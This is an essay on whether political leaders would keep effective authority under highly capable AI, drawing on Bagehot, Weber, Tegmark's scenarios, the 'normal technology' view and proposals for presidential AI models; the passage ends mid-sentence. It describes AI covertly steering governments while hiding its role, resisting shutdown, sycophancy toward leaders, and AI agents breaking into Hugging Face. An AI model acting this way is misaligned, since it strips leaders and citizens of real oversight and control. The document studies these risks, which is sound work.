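# Would Advanced AI Govern or Be Governed? The Role of Political Leaders under Highly Capable AI

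## Holding office and making the decisions

Political leaders have always relied on people who know more than they do about particular subjects. A finance minister need not be an economist, and few presidents could plan a military campaign. Highly capable AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human advisers and officials at most of the work of government, would change this reliance because it would be better than the leader at nearly everything, including judging other advisers. People who study AI governance disagree about what would follow. Some expect AI to remain a tool of human government. Others think it would let one leader rule more completely than any before, or that politicians would keep their offices while AI made the decisions. Still others expect, or hope, that AI will one day rule openly.

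At a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025, an audience member asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what kept him up at night. Altman asked what would happen if AI became so capable that "the President of the United States cannot do better than following" the advice of ChatGPT-7, his name for a future version of OpenAI's chatbot, "but can't really understand it either" (*Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025, official transcript). He also imagined being unable to improve on the system's decisions about OpenAI and telling it, "I fully hand it over. ChatGPT-7, you are in charge. Good luck."

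Altman distinguished this worry from two better-known ones, that an adversary might get superintelligence first and that an AI might resist shutdown. Each handover of a decision to AI "might be the right decision in any individual case", he said, but the danger is that together they move much of society's decision-making to a system it does not fully understand. Earlier in the session he had placed himself "very much in the tool camp", meaning that he regards AI as a tool and not a creature. The two remarks are compatible, because an AI with no wishes of its own can still end up determining what a government does.

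Altman illustrated this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a machine together played better than either alone, with the machine suggesting perhaps ten moves and the human picking one. By Altman's account this lasted two or three months, after which the machines had improved so much that the human only made the play worse. The analogy fits the part of a president's work that involves finding the best way to reach a given goal, since every chess player has the same goal, to win. But a president also has to choose the goals, such as how much growth to give up for cleaner air or which risks of war to accept, and being better at reaching goals does not settle those choices.

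### Nominal and effective authority

Altman's president still has the office, the staff and the signature, so she keeps her nominal authority, but she may have lost effective authority. Nominal authority is the recognised right to decide that comes with an office, regardless of who actually settles the decision. Effective authority is the power to determine what is actually done, so that if its holder wanted something different, the outcome would be different. A figurehead is an office-holder who has lost effective authority but still has nominal authority.

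The clause about different wishes matters because taking advice is not a sign that a leader has lost authority. Suppose a president signs all two hundred recommendations that an AI system sends her in a year. The number of signatures doesn't show whether she has effective authority. She has it if the system works out its recommendations from her aims, so that a president with other aims would have received and signed different ones. She doesn't have it if the same two hundred recommendations would have arrived whoever had won the election.

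A leader can therefore influence the outcome in two ways. The leader's wishes can shape the recommendation itself, which depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. The leader can also use an override, a decision that reverses or blocks what the system has recommended or done. Altman's second condition, that the president cannot understand the advice, weakens both, because she cannot check whether the recommendations follow from her aims and has no good grounds for choosing which ones to refuse.

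Written rules are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that a system may have more technical access than anyone authorised, or may influence the person who has the right to decide. It recommends examining what a system can cause as well as what it is permitted to do.

### The monarch and the amateur

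The English journalist Walter Bagehot described the gap between holding office and making decisions in the 1860s, when Britain's queen reigned and her ministers governed. In *The Cabinet*, the essay that opens his book on the English constitution, he divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and "efficient" parts, by which the constitution in fact works and rules. The Queen headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister the efficient part.

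Bagehot thought the dignified part was useful because a government must win authority before it can use it. The monarchy won that authority, he argued, since such institutions "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". He wrote in *The English Constitution* that the monarchy also acted as a "disguise" that let the real rulers change without heedless people noticing. If he was right, whoever governs behind a figurehead has a reason to keep it in place, and that applies to an AI system or its owner as readily as to a Victorian cabinet.

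Two of his cases show that the holder of an office can have much more or much less power than the title suggests. Lord North headed the ministry under George III and carried on the American war, which he hated, because the king wanted it. The king was the principal (the party on whose behalf a decision is made) and the minister was the agent (the party that advises on the decision or carries it out). By Victoria's time the offices still had the same names, but Bagehot could write that the Queen "must sign her own death-warrant" if both Houses of Parliament sent it up to her. George III is also the closest precedent for Altman's president. He used to read one large class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him it was nonsense to look, since he could not understand them. Those papers were routine and did not concern policy. Altman's case is worse because the papers that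 nobody can understand would be the important ones.

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing on bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, explained why rulers lose power to their officials even when no constitution takes it away. He held that any political master, whether a king, a parliament, an elected president or a whole people, is an amateur facing trained experts. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom failed because the administration ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. An absolute monarch was in this respect weaker than a constitutional one, because he had no public criticism to learn from and only his officials could tell him what was going on.

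Weber argued that experts could be indispensable without holding power. Otherwise, he observed, slaves would have governed every society that lived by their labour. By the same reasoning, AI doing all the work of the state would not by itself mean that AI runs the state. Weber also listed the ways rulers had defended themselves against experts. They sat experts in councils where one could check another, demanded written submissions and answered in the margin, and replaced awkward officials from the many people who wanted the job. Economists have since modelled the gap between formal and real authority, which in their model also depends largely on information.

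*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on who decides in organisations that use AI agents, starts from Weber's distinction between the right to command and the likelihood that anyone obeys. It argues that an AI agent has no ambition of its own and so makes a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. On this view, a gap between title and power remains, because power moves to the people who design and configure the system. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the system pursues the objective its designers meant to give it, which would fail if an AI resisted shutdown, as Altman fears.

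### Five tests of effective authority

Bagehot's and Weber's cases turn on a handful of practical questions, which serve equally well for an AI system:

1. Who sets the agenda? A president who picks among three plans drafted by an AI has had no say over the fourth plan that never reached her desk.
2. Who supplies the information? A defence minister learns of a troop movement only from the system that also recommends the response.
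3. Who can override? A governor rejects the system's budget, and the old budget stays in force.
4. Who carries the decision out? Frederick signed his decrees on serfdom, and his officials went on as before.
5. Who can remove whom? A cabinet cancels its contract for an AI system, and the ministries still open the next morning.

A leader can pass some of these and fail others. By Bagehot's account, the Crown in the early eighteenth century still chose the ministers while the nation chose the policy, so the king had considerable power of removal but little control over the agenda. A body can also have the power to remove those who appointed it. The Victorian Cabinet owed its existence to the House of Commons but could dissolve the House that had made it. *The Cabinet* describes it as a creature with "the power of destroying its creators".

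Losses of control over the agenda and information are the hardest to notice because they happen before the leader does anything. A leader who loses control this way would still sincerely say that she made every decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an article on AI in administration, distinguishes formal authority (*auctoritas*) from governing power (*potestas*). It describes leaders who still sign off on decisions but lose practical control of them because software has already processed and ranked the record and narrowed it to a few "reasonable" outcomes.

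A leader's power to override an AI is visible but easy to overrate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* lists what a human reviewer needs for approval to be meaningful: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. A minister with ten minutes to review a four-hundred-page recommendation has very little of this, even with the legal right to reject it.

Altman's president passes some of the tests and fails others. The system sets her options and supplies her information. Nothing in the story takes away her legal power to override the system or remove it, but using either power would, by assumption, make things worse. An unused veto can still influence decisions, as when an official drafts a bill with the president's likely objections in mind. Her veto can influence ChatGPT-7 this way only if the system takes her aims into account, and she would have difficulty finding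 out whether it does.

### Four futures and who controls the AI

The possible futures differ first in who holds office and who determines the outcome. A human leader may do both, using AI as an instrument, while courts, voters and officials limit the leader as they do now. The leader may instead use AI to escape those limits. A talk published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously in the United States: earlier technologies expanded the presidency but left it subject to human limitations, which AI removes. Similarly, in Weber's example, officials could not have ignored Frederick's decrees if machines had carried them out. In the remaining futures, AI determines the outcome, either while a human holds office or while holding office itself.

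Two existing classifications partly cover this topic. Al Lily (2024), in *The AI president*, sorts possible AI leaders by their level of responsibility, the voting system and how binding their decisions are. The resulting types include an AI Consultant, an AI Minister, an AI President and an AI Dictator. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes twelve outcomes for a world that has set out to build superintelligence and asks readers, among other questions, whether they want humans or machines in control. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises each outcome in a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The placements below are based on the ordinary meaning of Al Lily's names and on Tegmark's descriptions.

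| Future | Who holds the title | Who determines the outcome | Who controls the AI | Type of AI leader | Aftermath scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as instrument | Human leader | Human leader, within limits others can enforce | The leader's government, or a company working for it | AI Consultant | Enslaved god, with accountable controllers |
| AI as the leader's means of total control | Human leader | The leader alone | The leader | None | Enslaved god, with one controller; 1984 in part |
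| AI deciding behind a human office | Human leader | The AI, or whoever configures it | A company, or nobody | AI Consultant whose advice nobody refuses | Protector god |
| AI ruling openly | The AI | The AI, or whoever configures it | A company, or nobody | AI Minister (in one field), AI President, AI Dictator | Benevolent dictator |

The AI Consultant appears twice because whether advice is binding is a matter of nominal authority. Advice with no legal force may still settle every decision, as it does for Altman's president, and a scheme based on legal force cannot distinguish her from a leader who consults the same system but makes up her own mind. The opposite mismatch exists in Albania, where software called Diella has the title of "AI minister" but a politician has the authority. A decree makes the prime minister responsible for Diella's functioning, as Kayser-Bril reported in *AI avatars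 have been in politics for a decade*.

Tegmark's scenarios separate the rows better, since he describes who rules. In the enslaved god scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill, which covers both futures where a human determines the outcome. In the 1984 scenario, a human-run surveillance state bans research toward superintelligence, so the scenario matches the row on total control only in its politics. The protector god scenario is the most extreme form of Bagehot's disguise. The AI steers events while preserving people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. A prime minister in that world would believe she passed all five tests, so her belief would not be evidence that she did.

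The benevolent dictator rules openly. In Tegmark's scenario, its builders voluntarily give up control once they have worked out how to make the system aim for a flourishing human society. It then sets the goal, watches everyone and carries out all punishments itself. People may choose among sectors of the Earth devoted to knowledge, art, religion or pleasure, and most approve of the arrangement. Those who want more say in shaping their society keep quiet, because a challenge would be suicidal. People choose from a wide range of lives that they had no part in defining, which is the agenda test applied to the whole planet.

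Several of the twelve scenarios don't fit in the table because they have either no superintelligence or no humans left to hold office. The gatekeeper scenario is hard to classify. Its AI interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, so humans could go on governing everything else. Effective authority can evidently be divided by subject, so a leader could have it over schools but not over technology.

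Who controls the AI matters as well as whether it makes the decisions. If a company can change the system's objective, a president who follows the system's advice is ultimately following the company, and a prime minister who believes the system is his instrument may be getting the supplier's opinions. Weber thought that only private business knew more than the state's officials, and only in its own field. A firm that trains a model would have that advantage over any ministry that rents it. Al Lily likewise considers it a significant drawback of AI leaders that the programmer's capabilities and intentions will always limit them. The old defence of playing one expert against another would need several independent suppliers, but the market is narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure of 88 per cent for the share of companies' paid language model use that went to Anthropic,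 OpenAI and Google, though governments may buy differently.

Control by the leader carries its own risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats elections as a way for the people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, and notes that a government can strengthen its control while weakening the people's. Several parties can also lose control at once without anyone else gaining it, and then no minister, company or electorate could change what the system does.

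## The view that AI will remain an instrument of human government

Many who expect leaders to stay in charge of AI also expect it to change government a great deal. They think an AI system has only the power people give it, and that people can keep deciding how much to give, however capable the systems become. The fullest argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, has a practical programme for keeping politicians in charge of AI. There is also a separate argument from constitutional law.

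### Power as something people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without governing them. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

Proponents of this view distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't automatically bring power. For example, an AI system that could plan a war better than any general would still have no army unless someone gave it control of one.

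Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence focus instead on alignment, because they assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever people do and hope that it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods from cybersecurity and engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs for its task, monitoring and auditing what it does, and fitting circuit breakers that halt it when it misbehaves. For example, a system that drafts a finance ministry's budget would have no credentials for moving money. They also expect organisations to try a system on small tasks before trusting it with consequential ones, so a system that misreads its instructions would fail while the stakes were low.

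Slow adoption gives people time to do all this. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of a method from the innovation that turns it into products and the diffusion of those products through society. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Testing the model does not show whether the product is useful. The essay's example is a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time nobody needed the prediction. A government could make the same mistake with a system that seems to predict riots because its data include police deployments.

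In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which puts more weight on deployment. They argue that benefits and harms come when people use AI, so there are many points between developing AI and using it in government at which someone can intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that human work will shift towards controlling AI, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying tasks for it and monitoring the results. Industrialisation brought a similar shift, as people who had lifted and carried things increasingly operated and watched over machines. If they are right, a minister would spend less of the day comparing policies and more of it stating what a policy should achieve and checking that AI systems had pursued it.

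It is unclear how many decisions this would leave to the leader. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of a chief executive's decisions, and asks what human brains would do once machines had taken over from them. But a chief executive who made few decisions could still have effective authority if the AI systems worked toward his aims.

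The claim that AI's power comes from access that people grant is harder to defend. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents got into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorisation. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, by the law firm Baker Botts (2026), connects the incident with the government's later enforcement efforts. The breach supports the warning in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* that permissions are a poor guide to what a system can do. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend controls because systems fail.

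Practical obstacles also slow adoption less in a leader's office than in a factory. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors before they gained much from them, whereas a prime minister needs only a phone to ask a chatbot about a policy. *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) recounts that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, admitted in 2025 that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion". OpenAI offered the whole American federal workforce access to ChatGPT for a nominal price. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies.

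Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy and society at large, but it leaves a large gap when the question is whether presidents and prime ministers, who command armed forces, will stay in control.

### The Tony Blair Institute's division of labour

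The institute published *Leading in the Age of AI: How to Build an AI-Enabled State* in September 2026, amid growing public anxiety about AI. Koopman (2026) reported in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* that Blair, the former British prime minister, argued that governments could not protect themselves from AI by ignoring it. *Leading in the Age of AI* applies that view to the state itself. In a one-line summary on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the institute calls for "a stronger centre driving technological transformation across the state".

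In a report covered by The National, Keegan McBride proposes that governments use machines to gather strategic intelligence, identify threats and simulate a policy's probable consequences before committing to it. Departments would share data through secure common systems, and an institutional memory would preserve past decisions and their lessons. McBride wants governments to build all this into their routine operations instead of running small experiments. Politicians would still make the decisions and remain democratically responsible for them. McBride describes the aim as to "automate intelligence to elevate judgment", and argues that AI can lay out options and consequences but cannot decide which risks to accept.

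Suppose a cabinet is considering a flood barrier. An AI system estimates that the barrier would cost two billion pounds and cut the yearly chance of a flood in the capital from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The cabinet then decides whether the added safety is worth the money. Its decision would depend on how much ministers cared about floods relative to taxes, so they have effective authority over the choice.

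However, somebody has to decide which harms the simulation counts, how many years it covers and which alternatives it runs. If nobody includes the option of moving people off the flood plain, the cabinet may never discuss it. On the five tests, the programme gives the machines control over much of the agenda and most of the information, and relies on the politicians' power to override them. That information would include the reasons for past decisions, because new ministers would learn from the system's institutional memory why their predecessors had acted as they did.

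Keeping advice separate from decisions would therefore require someone outside the system to examine its assumptions. Koopman notes that the institute has also called for a much bigger system of independent testing and assurance. This could help if the testers examined what a simulation leaves out as well as how accurate it is. A cabinet could also ask for the same forecast under several sets of assumptions to see where a technical estimate had settled a political question.

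The institute has an interest in governments buying such tools. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, an earlier paper with the AI company Faculty, it imagined every minister making decisions with the help of a "National Policy Twin". Citing sources inside the institute, Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva later reported in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that it was developing decision tools for political leaders and planned to sell them to governments. They also reported that Larry Ellison, the founder of the database company Oracle, had given or pledged £257 million to the institute. The institute declined to comment. The proposal may still be sound, but a government that bought its simulations from its policy adviser would depend on one supplier for both the options and advice on choosing among them.

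### The argument from legal office

Lawyers can argue for human control without predicting anything about the technology. The argument is that the powers of government belong to offices that only persons can hold, so an AI system has only the governmental powers that a person delegates to it.

The American constitution explicitly assigns the power to govern to human officeholders. Article II vests the executive power in a president, who must be a natural-born citizen at least thirty-five years old, must swear an oath, and serves as commander in chief. Under Article I, a bill normally becomes law when the president signs it, and no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Article II also lets the president demand a written opinion from the head of each department, but doesn't oblige the president to follow it.

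The law also limits how a president can delegate power. Section 301 of Title 3 of the United States Code allows the president to delegate functions to the head of a department or agency, or to an official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. Under the section, the president remains responsible for what they do. Altman's president could not use it to delegate her powers to ChatGPT-7, which is neither an agency head nor an official whom the Senate could confirm.

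Courts have applied similar ideas to computers. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his tax debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no such decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

Legislatures can loosen this rule. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, but only if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. The Albanian decree on Diella similarly makes the prime minister responsible for the system.

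These provisions protect leaders' nominal authority well. They also have practical value, because they give legal backing to a president who rejects an AI's advice or a minister who cancels the contract for the system. But they do not regulate who drafts the options or supplies the facts, and requiring a person to sign a decision does not ensure that the person made it.

### Claims of control in autumn 2026

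Donald Trump presented himself as the safeguard, posting in September 2026 that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). For this to work, the president would have to know what AI systems were doing and have some means of stopping them. Intelligence would not help him do either without information about the systems. The American government's centre for AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A president who relied on it would still depend on the companies that build the systems for much of his information about them.

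On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He called it a "constitution", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of controls. The table combines the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) with the dates that officials and companies set on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

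| Commitment | Who does the work | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The company | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Check that the controls work and fix faults | A team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Assess the controls independently | An external auditor or evaluator | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
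| Oversee the teams and auditors | An independent committee of the company's board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies joined voluntarily, and the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts notes that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. According to the Accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

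Older laws still bind the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several of them. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts adds that the group will consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies. These bodies give the government some power over the signatories that does not depend on the Accord.

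Full compliance with the Accord would do little to settle who governs. The Accord calls for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", meaning as the companies intend. A model that advised the president exactly as its developer wished could therefore pass all four layers, none of which gives the president a way to change a model's objective or withdraw it from use.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, treated human control of AI as something governments still had to secure. He told members of parliament on 30 November that people must control AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong, and that developers must be transparent and overseen by independent experts. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute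 had warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

When Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* appeared in September, more than twenty countries had backed a Finnish-led declaration that AI should remain under human control and that developers should have to test frontier models before release. The United States, China and Britain had not. The declaration and Burnham's speech are good evidence that many leaders want to govern AI, but poor evidence that they do, since a figurehead could sincerely say the same.

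### Who shaped the decision

The main objection to the instrument view is that the person legally responsible for a decision may not be the one who shaped it. English law has long allowed this for convenience. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could not personally make every decision statutes assign to them. It treated an official's decision as the minister's own, for which the minister answers to Parliament. A minister can therefore be legally responsible for thousands of decisions she has never heard of.

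AI can enter this process without any change in the law. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former British officials, advisers, technologists and members of parliament, most of them anonymously. They described a quiet handover of control in the advice and intelligence that government decisions rest on. AI was summarising ministers' briefings, and an act of parliament included text from a language model. Parliament passed that act in the usual way, and the vote did not show that a language model had written part of it.

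Dunn's interviews are good evidence that AI is now involved in selecting information and framing options within government. They do not show that ministers have lost effective authority, because ministers with different aims might have received different briefings. Still, many small handovers of such work to AI could add up to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence without any seizure of power.

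The same objection applies to military command, where the stakes are higher. A submission by the Australian National University to the United Nations warns that AI advice on whether to use force may displace human judgement and disrupt chains of command. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave leaders less able to use their own expertise. A commander in chief would still give the order in each of these cases, so Article II would be satisfied.

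Defenders of the instrument view can reply that institutions have long governed experts who know more than ministers. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, for example, the Bank's specialists set interest rates, and few chancellors of the exchequer could do it better. But the Treasury specifies in writing what counts as price stability, such as inflation of 2 per cent, and section 19 lets it give the Bank directions in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval. If a chancellor wanted 4 per cent inflation, the Bank would set different interest rates, so she has effective authority over monetary policy without choosing a rate. She can also check the Bank's performance, because a separate statistical office publishes the inflation figures.

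A government could treat AI the same way wherever a leader can state the aim in advance and someone independent of the system can measure the result. This is probably possible for hospital waiting times, but not for avoiding a war, because nobody can observe whether different advice would have caused or prevented one. The reply is therefore stronger for routine administration than for the decisions that people most want a leader to make.

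Human institutions can lose real power without AI. The Institute for Government (2024), a British think tank, found that the Cabinet had ceased to be effective. It kept an important constitutional role, but others took the big decisions, and the Treasury stepped in because the centre of government lacked a strategy. Bagehot had placed the Cabinet at the centre of the "efficient" part of the constitution, which does the governing, but it had become partly "dignified", or ceremonial. Still, the prime minister could dismiss the minister in charge of the Treasury. If power moved to a supplier's AI model instead, no such minister would be in charge of it.

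Whether the old methods will carry over depends partly on how many people remain in the administration. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, contend that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, a minister will still have officials to question. But she will learn less from them if they have all consulted the same model, because they may separately repeat its errors, and she could easily mistake this for agreement between experts.

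## The view that AI will make leaders more powerful

Officials can delay a leader's order, leak it to the press or refuse to carry it out. When Richard Nixon's White House kept a list of his political enemies, the leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to use it to choose whom to audit. As Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) explains, the president could have dismissed them, but they believed they had an independent duty to execute the law faithfully. Nixon therefore had nominal but not effective authority over the tax service on this matter.

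Some legal scholars and AI researchers expect AI to end this kind of resistance by replacing the people who offer it. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) note that a civil servant who refuses to break the law has some legal protection against dismissal, and one who obeys an unlawful order might face prosecution under the next president. Officials also have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system would by default have none of these reasons to resist, because its developers would optimise it for obedience. They would also design it to keep secrets, whereas people inside the government exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. AI could also finish an unlawful operation before a court could stop it.

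O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Their argument is a forecast that assumes no law requires government AI to behave differently.

### Five ways to enlarge a presidency

The fullest version of the argument is *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), the talk published by LawAI and mentioned earlier. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, describes five mechanisms by which AI would remove the human limitations that held back even Abraham Lincoln, who used the telegraph to command armies from Washington. He thinks today's systems, or those of the next few years, would be enough to do this.

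The first is emergency powers, which let presidents do a great deal, usually with deference from the courts. Rozenshtein argues that these powers did limited damage because emergencies such as Pearl Harbor were rare and ended, but AI-assisted attacks on power grids and banks could make the threat permanent. The government might begin screening financial transactions during a two-day attack and never stop. The president's own AI systems might also judge what counted as an emergency. But Rozenshtein notes that more than forty national emergencies were already in force, so AI would speed up an old trend.

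The second mechanism is perfect enforcement. American law contains far more offences than prosecutors can pursue, so they choose which cases to bring. AI that could detect every violation would make this leniency optional, and a president might claim that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully forbids it. In Rozenshtein's example, the Department of Homeland Security builds a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each person. The result would be harsher than Congress intended, because Congress set penalties assuming that officials would ignore minor cases. But enforcement without exceptions would also catch the president's friends, so a leader would gain most by using the system selectively.

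Third, AI could let a president dominate public information. The First Amendment restricts the government's power over other people's speech but not its own speech, and until now the cost of staff and airtime has limited how much it could say. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a parent in Ohio who worries about crime reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while a neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads about a partisan attack on due process. This is the least certain of the five, because the president's opponents would have AI too and part of the scenario depends on social media companies agreeing to demote news of the hearings.

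The fourth mechanism is secrecy in national security. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has described a "double black box", in which AI systems whose decisions even their designers cannot fully explain would operate inside agencies whose work is classified. Congress and the courts would be unable to see these systems, or to understand them if given access.

These four mechanisms expand what a presidency can do. The fifth would give the president control over how the executive branch does it.

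### A model of the president's preferences

The unitary executive is the American constitutional theory that the president controls all executive power. The Supreme Court moved further towards it in June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission and other "independent" agencies without cause. Point of Order cautions that the power to remove officials is only part of the larger question of whether the president may direct them.

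Rozenshtein thinks the law was never the main obstacle. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom don't know what the president wants or would rather not do it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. AI could solve Eisenhower's problem with a system that Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", which would work as follows:

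1. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts, and keep updating it.
2. Agencies pass their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which compares them with what the president would probably want.
3. The model generates presidential opinions on matters the president has never considered. Even a diligent president has time for perhaps thirty major issues, but the model could check a rule on wetland permits against the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic labels against his agricultural priorities.
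4. White House staff periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions, and his answers correct it.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation, Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on how this would work. Rozenshtein described an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before putting any policy into effect. He expected it to matter least in the White House, where people already know what the president wants, and most in remote parts of the bureaucracy. Individual rulings on benefits, immigration and taxes would be the easiest place to start. A model that scored asylum applications, for example, could be set to refuse nearly everyone under one president and accept nearly everyone under the next.

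The asylum example meets the definition of effective authority because a president with different wishes would get different outcomes. Of the five tests, the model would mainly help with the one about who carries out the decision, where Truman expected Eisenhower to fail.

Goldsmith doubted that the American government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not build the all-encompassing version, but said that even a 10 per cent increase in the executive's power would be a very big change. Goldsmith also asked why this would be bad, given that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same power in the hands of the politician they most oppose. In the lecture he goes further, suggesting that the slowness and independence of officials may be what protects Americans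 from tyranny.

### A model in the Oval Office

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity for the website Lawfare, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate presidential power but disagrees about how. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* argues that a president would gain less by pushing his opinions down through the bureaucracy than by pulling its information up into a single model that helps him decide.

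DiNapoli sketches a central interface for the president, connected to separate AI agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. Each agent could cover a department, such as State or Defense, or a task, such as briefing or legal analysis. Keeping their data separate might stop a fact invented by one agent from spreading to the others. He imagines John F. Kennedy consulting such a model during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his advisers. The CIA had vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, so a second source of analysis could have been valuable.

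Few existing rules would constrain the president's use of the model. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep the president's questions and the model's answers. DiNapoli asks whether a president who simply deferred to the model would be abdicating responsibility. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill, but nobody has settled how much independent thought the decision requires.

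Rozenshtein's model would make officials carry out the president's wishes, while DiNapoli's would supply the information the president uses to form those wishes. A president who no longer had to rely on the CIA's account of Cuba would have to rely on the model's instead. Using separate agents would help less than it might seem if they all ran on the same underlying model.

DiNapoli also warns that AI sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could create an echo chamber around the president. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested a related tendency in a business setting. They asked eight models from different companies how much a fictional firm should invest, and told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They also showed the models that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached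 $9.8 million. Cutting the investment would raise that year's income at the expense of later growth.

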